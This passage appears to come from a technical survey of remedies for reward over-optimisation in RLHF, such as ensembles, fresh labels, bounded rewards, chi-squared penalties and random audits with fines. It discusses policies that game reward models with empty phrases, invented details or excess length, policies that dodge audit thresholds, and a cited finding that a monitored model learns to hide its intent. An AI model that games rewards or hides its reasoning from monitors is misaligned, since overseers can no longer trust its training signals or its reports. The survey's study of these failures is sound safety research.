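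The researchers trained five reward models of 44 million parameters on identical data, varying only the initial last layer and the order of the examples. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation, but averaging did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With those labels, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 75% compared with a typical single model. In PPO training, the cautious rules alone reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. Its weight λ was 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model had needed.

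These labels came from a gold reward model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 models of the largest size were almost equally accurate, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

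Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, including when they were wrong. An ensemble from five pretraining runs therefore worked better than an ensemble from a single run, and both worked better than a single reward model. But pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, and the ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* each came from a single pretraining run.

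Some faults remained even with the more varied ensembles. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote overly short summaries, those trained for summary quality wrote overly long ones, and assistants overused stock answer formats. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to errors that all the members share. A likely source is the preference data. If labellers tend to choose longer summaries, every model trained on their choices can learn to favour length.

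Scores from different reward models are also hard to compare, because Bradley–Terry scores have no absolute level. One model may score every response to a prompt 5 points higher than another does, and the lowest score then always comes from the same model. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty during reward model training that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

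### Fresh labels in repeated rounds

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses in its training data. Developers can counter this by labelling the policy's current responses and retraining the reward model, as Bai and colleagues did in 2022.

Gao and colleagues predicted that covering a distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to gold reward. This follows from their formula for reinforcement learning. If α and β stay the same, each stage adds

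(d/k)(α − β log(d/k))

to the gold reward. If the distances also add up, the k stages together give

d(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term is the benefit of the extra rounds. With the earlier coefficients of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a single reward model brings gold reward to a peak of 0.90 at d = 4.48. Four rounds over the same total distance would bring it to 0.90 + 0.2 × 4.48 × log 4 = 2.14. If the developer went further and took every round to its own peak, k rounds would achieve k times the gain of one.

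This can't hold indefinitely as rounds are added. The formula's slope is infinite at d = 0, so dividing a fixed distance into ever smaller stages would produce unlimited gold reward. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail below some minimum distance, which would limit k.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their main reward models had 70 million. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled new responses to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance if each round had restarted from the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

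The best reward model in the fourth round was trained on all the labels collected so far. A model trained only on the latest labels, which were no more numerous than the first round's, also did far better than the first round's model. New labels therefore help not only by adding data but also by covering the policy's current responses.

The formula assumes that each round starts where the previous one stopped. When Wolf and colleagues trained this way, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with mean gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth. However, every round ran for 6,000 PPO steps, whether or not gold reward had peaked. Shorter rounds might have avoided the damage, so the experiment does not refute the prediction, but it does show that a new reward model may not repair a policy that is already badly over-optimised.

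The content of the labels matters as well as their timing. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments. A stronger Claude model acted as the expert, giving detailed written feedback and a score. The proxy was a judge built from the same model as the policy. Ye and Benton first trained directly on the expert's scores, then measured how much of the resulting gain each cheaper method achieved.

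Training against the unmodified judge achieved 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for experiment plans. Rewriting the judge's instructions in response to fresh feedback raised this to 35% for stories, mostly after the first rewrite, but did not help with plans. Fine-tuning the judge on the expert's written feedback achieved about 80% of the gain for stories with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments, and all of it for plans with 10 times fewer.

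When the researchers used more assessments, fine-tuning on the written feedback achieved the whole gain for stories. But when they trained a reward model on only the scores from the same number of assessments, the policy over-optimised within 200 steps in every round. They ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was a language model. Human feedback would contain human errors, and a further round would repeat any error that the labellers kept making.

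### Bounded rewards

Very high scores are often less trustworthy than moderate ones, so developers can reduce the incentive to pursue them. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose two design principles: the reward should have an upper limit, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. They also found that it helps to measure each score relative to that of a reference response. Their method, Preference As Reward, combines these ideas by replacing the score r with

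σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a response from the reference policy. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference response. Raising a response's lead from 0 to 1 increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004.

The researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO, and a judge model compared its answers with the ones it gave before that training. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length.

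| Method | After a full pass through the data | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Averaging the parameters of five reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaling rewards between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Ordinary PPO collapsed completely, and Preference As Reward did not. It also kept its win rate through a second pass, when the other two methods declined. But it did not improve the best checkpoint, so a developer who could identify the right moment to stop would do about as well with ordinary PPO. The benefit is that the moment no longer has to be exact. (The paper's abstract gives a lead of at least 5 percentage points over competing methods. The actual lead over the rescaling method after one pass was 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length correction.)

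The toy example with three responses behaves similarly. If the full answer A is the reference response, the new rewards are 0.50 for A, 0.27 for the half-right answer B and 0.88 for the empty phrase C. The highest mean gold reward at any λ rises only from 0.59 to 0.61. C still has the highest reward, so a policy with a small enough λ will give C every time. Fu and colleagues likewise expect reward hacking to return if training goes on long enough.

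Part of the benefit of bounding the reward may be specific to PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make these predictions unstable. When they used GRPO, which has no critic, ordinary training did not collapse and their method improved it only slightly. Bounding the reward also can't stop a policy from exploiting a judge that outputs only YES or NO, because that reward is already bounded.

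### A steeper charge for rare responses

Some dangerous policies have a very small KL divergence from the original model. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, the policy raised the frequency of one kind of response from one in a trillion to one in 1,000, and its divergence was only about 0.02 nats. A harmless policy that raises the share of an ordinary response from 40% to 50% has about the same divergence.

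*Correlated Proxies* proposes a penalty based on chi-squared (χ²) divergence instead:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1.

The χ² divergence is 0.04 for the harmless policy and about 0.001²/10⁻¹², or one million, for the dangerous one. KL divergence averages the *logarithm* of π(y)/π₀(y) over the policy's responses, whereas χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. If a response is ten times rarer under the reference policy, its ratio is ten times as large, but the logarithm of that ratio rises by only 2.3.

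The χ² penalty also comes with a guarantee. Rescale the proxy and gold rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and let c be their correlation there. The proxy then equals c times the gold reward plus an error e, which is uncorrelated with gold reward and has variance 1 − c². Under a new policy, the mean of e is

Σ π₀(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1) · e(y).

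By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √((1 − c²)χ²). Subtracting the largest possible error from the gain in proxy reward gives

gold gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − c²)χ²)] / c.

In the toy example, c is 0.73. At λ = 1, the inequality guarantees that mean gold reward rises by at least 0.070 on its original scale, and the actual rise is 0.075. At λ = 0.5, the inequality allows a fall of up to 0.58, and the actual fall is 0.53.

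The proposed objective is therefore the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ², with a smaller multiple when the correlation is higher. The guarantee covers any kind of error, but a developer has to know the correlation, and estimating it requires some gold scores.

The paper also penalises divergence from the reference policy in how often the agent reaches each state and takes each action there. It does so because an agent that acts repeatedly can choose almost the same actions as the reference policy and still end up in very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time saved money but left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true reward in four settings, where higher is better.

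| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions only | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ², actions only | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a |
| χ², states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a |

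Most of the improvement for glucose came from including states in the penalty, and switching from KL to χ² added little. For a chatbot that gives single answers, penalising states makes no difference, so only the switch to χ² matters. That switch raised the true reward by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across KL runs with different random seeds. The experiments therefore support χ² less strongly than the theory does.

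Each figure also comes from the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, and a developer could not identify that weight from the proxy alone. χ² heavily penalises every response that is rare under the reference policy, including any that are better than its usual answers.

### Caution when a small change would reverse the verdict

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the training step for each response separately. In GRPO and similar methods, the sign of a response's advantage (its reward relative to the group average) decides whether training makes the response more or less likely. An error in the reward model can flip this sign, so that training reinforces a response it should discourage.

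The method estimates how easily the sign could change. A reward model's last layer multiplies a vector of features, h, by a vector of weights, w. The advantage of response j is therefore w · (hⱼ − h̄), where h̄ is the average feature vector in the group. Changing w by a vector of length ε alters this advantage by at most ε‖hⱼ − h̄‖, so the smallest change that can reverse its sign has length

Δⱼ = |advantage| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖.

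Training then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but their features are 1 and 5 units from the group average, so their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first response keeps 60% of its advantage, while the second gets a multiplier of −1, so training discourages it. The method thus reduces a response's advantage more when its features are unusual, unless its score also stands out clearly.

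The researchers tested six combinations of model and task, with a larger model as the gold standard, and the method had the highest win rate in five. With a 1-billion-parameter model that wrote summaries, it beat the human-written reference 60% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary training and 47% for the best alternative. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it led the best alternative by only 91.2% to 90.0%. In the sixth combination, it won 66% of the time, compared with 78% for the method that restricts the policy to the kinds of response the reward model was trained on.

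An ensemble of three reward models won only 6% of comparisons in the 1-billion-parameter test, fewer than ordinary training did. The researchers had made each model smaller to keep the total size comparable. The successful ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used five full-sized reward models, which required more computing.

In the 1-billion-parameter test, the new method's final gold reward was higher than the peak of ordinary training, so stopping ordinary training at the perfect moment would not have matched it. But the method still needed a KL penalty, and gold reward collapsed when λ was 0.001. It also can't detect large scoring errors. If an empty phrase scores far above the rest of its group, a small change to the weights won't reverse the sign, and training reinforces the phrase almost as strongly as before.

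Too much caution can also limit how much a policy improves. The standard worst-case approach judges each policy by the lowest reward it would receive under any plausible reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that this is often too pessimistic, and instead uses regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy under the same plausible reward model. If a plausible reward model lowers every response's score by 10, the policy's reward falls by 10 but its regret doesn't change, because the best policy's reward also falls by 10. In the paper's experiments, gold reward peaked at 1.43 with the regret method. The worst-case approach reached only 0.79, less than ordinary training with either PPO (1.20) or GRPO (1.27).

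### Audits by a stronger judge

If a reliable judge is too expensive to score every response, developers can use it to audit some of them. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (October 2026), the study in which policies learned to invent details or evade factual questions. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 600 steps against a reward model from the same family. The auditor's score was the average of the scores from two 8-billion-parameter reward models, and this average also served as the gold reward.

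An unaudited response earned its proxy reward. An audited one earned its gold reward minus a fine:

gold reward − F · max(0, gap − τ).

Here the gap is the response's proxy reward minus its gold reward, F is the size of the fine, and τ is a tolerance that 90% of the starting policy's responses met. The researchers varied the chance of an audit, p, but kept p × F at 1. A response whose gap was 1 above the tolerance therefore faced either a 2% chance of losing 50 or a 20% chance of losing 5. Under the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, these two penalties should deter equally well.

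Because training now used the gold reward, that reward was no longer a neutral measure of the results. The main measure was instead how often two Gemma 4 judge models preferred the trained policy's response to the starting policy's on 300 prompts. The table also shows how much of the gain in proxy reward came without a matching gain in gold reward.

| Condition | Share audited | Fine, F | Win rate | Proxy gain without gold gain | Length (tokens) |
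|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% | 41% | 424 |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% | 423 |
| Rare, severe audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% | 479 |
| Intermediate audits | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% | 416 |
| Frequent, mild audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% | 504 |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% | 470 |
| Gold reward for every response | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −26% | 525 |
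| Length penalty, no audits | 0% | – | 60.4% | 60% | 152 |
| Lower of two proxies, no audits | 0% | – | 61.4% | 22% | 728 |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Each tenfold increase in the chance of an audit raised the win rate by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the increase came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and the further rise at 20% was smaller than the variation between runs at 5%.

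Rare fines probably make the training signal too erratic. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and at an audit probability of p = 2%, only 15% of these groups contained an audited response, compared with 83% at p = 20%. When a severe fine occurred, it could dominate the update. The most negative advantage was −28.7 with rare audits and −7.5 with frequent ones.

When 5% of responses were audited, most of the improvement seems to have come from the deterrent effect of fines rather than from the extra gold reward that audits add to training. Auditing at that rate raised the win rate by 4.3 points with fines but only 1.4 points without them. The researchers did not run the same check at 20%.

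Targeted audits checked a response whenever the Qwen reward model scored it much higher than a Llama reward model did. They achieved about 70% of the improvement that came from using the gold reward for every response. Their lead over random audits of 5% of responses was not statistically clear. They also used more audits than planned, because the two reward models disagreed more often as the policy changed. Per audit, targeted and random audits were about equally effective.

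A policy can also learn to evade a predictable rule. Under targeted audits, slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold, although the difference from random audits was not statistically clear. Wang and colleagues also cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning learns to hide its intent.

The judges rated both the length penalty and the mixed ensemble worse than no remedy. The length penalty made answers much shorter and lowered their gold reward. The ensemble used the lower of the Qwen and Llama reward models' scores, and its answers grew to 728 tokens. Both reward models tended to score longer answers higher, so taking the lower score could not remove that bias.

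The result for the ensemble is less certain than that for the length penalty. The ensemble's gold reward was slightly higher than without a remedy (1.78 compared with 1.67), so the gold reward and the judges' verdicts conflict on whether it helped. It also had only two runs, and their win rates differed considerably.

The audit results come from one small policy and one reward model. Developers of the strongest models may have no better judge to use as the auditor, and an audit can't penalise an error that the auditor shares with the proxy.

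### Causes and remaining failures

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Movement away from the reference policy | Rare responses with very large errors cost little |
| Retrained judge | Known phrases that fool the judge | Policies may find new phrases |
| Ensemble | Errors that differ between reward models | All members may share an error |
| Fresh labels in rounds | Responses unlike the reward model's training data | Labellers may repeat their errors, and an over-optimised policy may not recover |
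| Bounded reward | Pursuit of extreme scores | A bad response can still have the highest score |
| χ² penalty | Rare responses with very large errors | Good rare responses also become expensive |
| Sign-based weighting | Verdicts that a small change would reverse | Confident errors keep most of their influence |
| Regret method | Excessive caution about an uncertain score | The plausible reward models may all miss the same error |
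| Random audits with fines | Proxy reward without matching gold reward | The auditor may be wrong or too expensive |
| Length penalty | Preference for long answers | Answers may become too short, and other errors remain |
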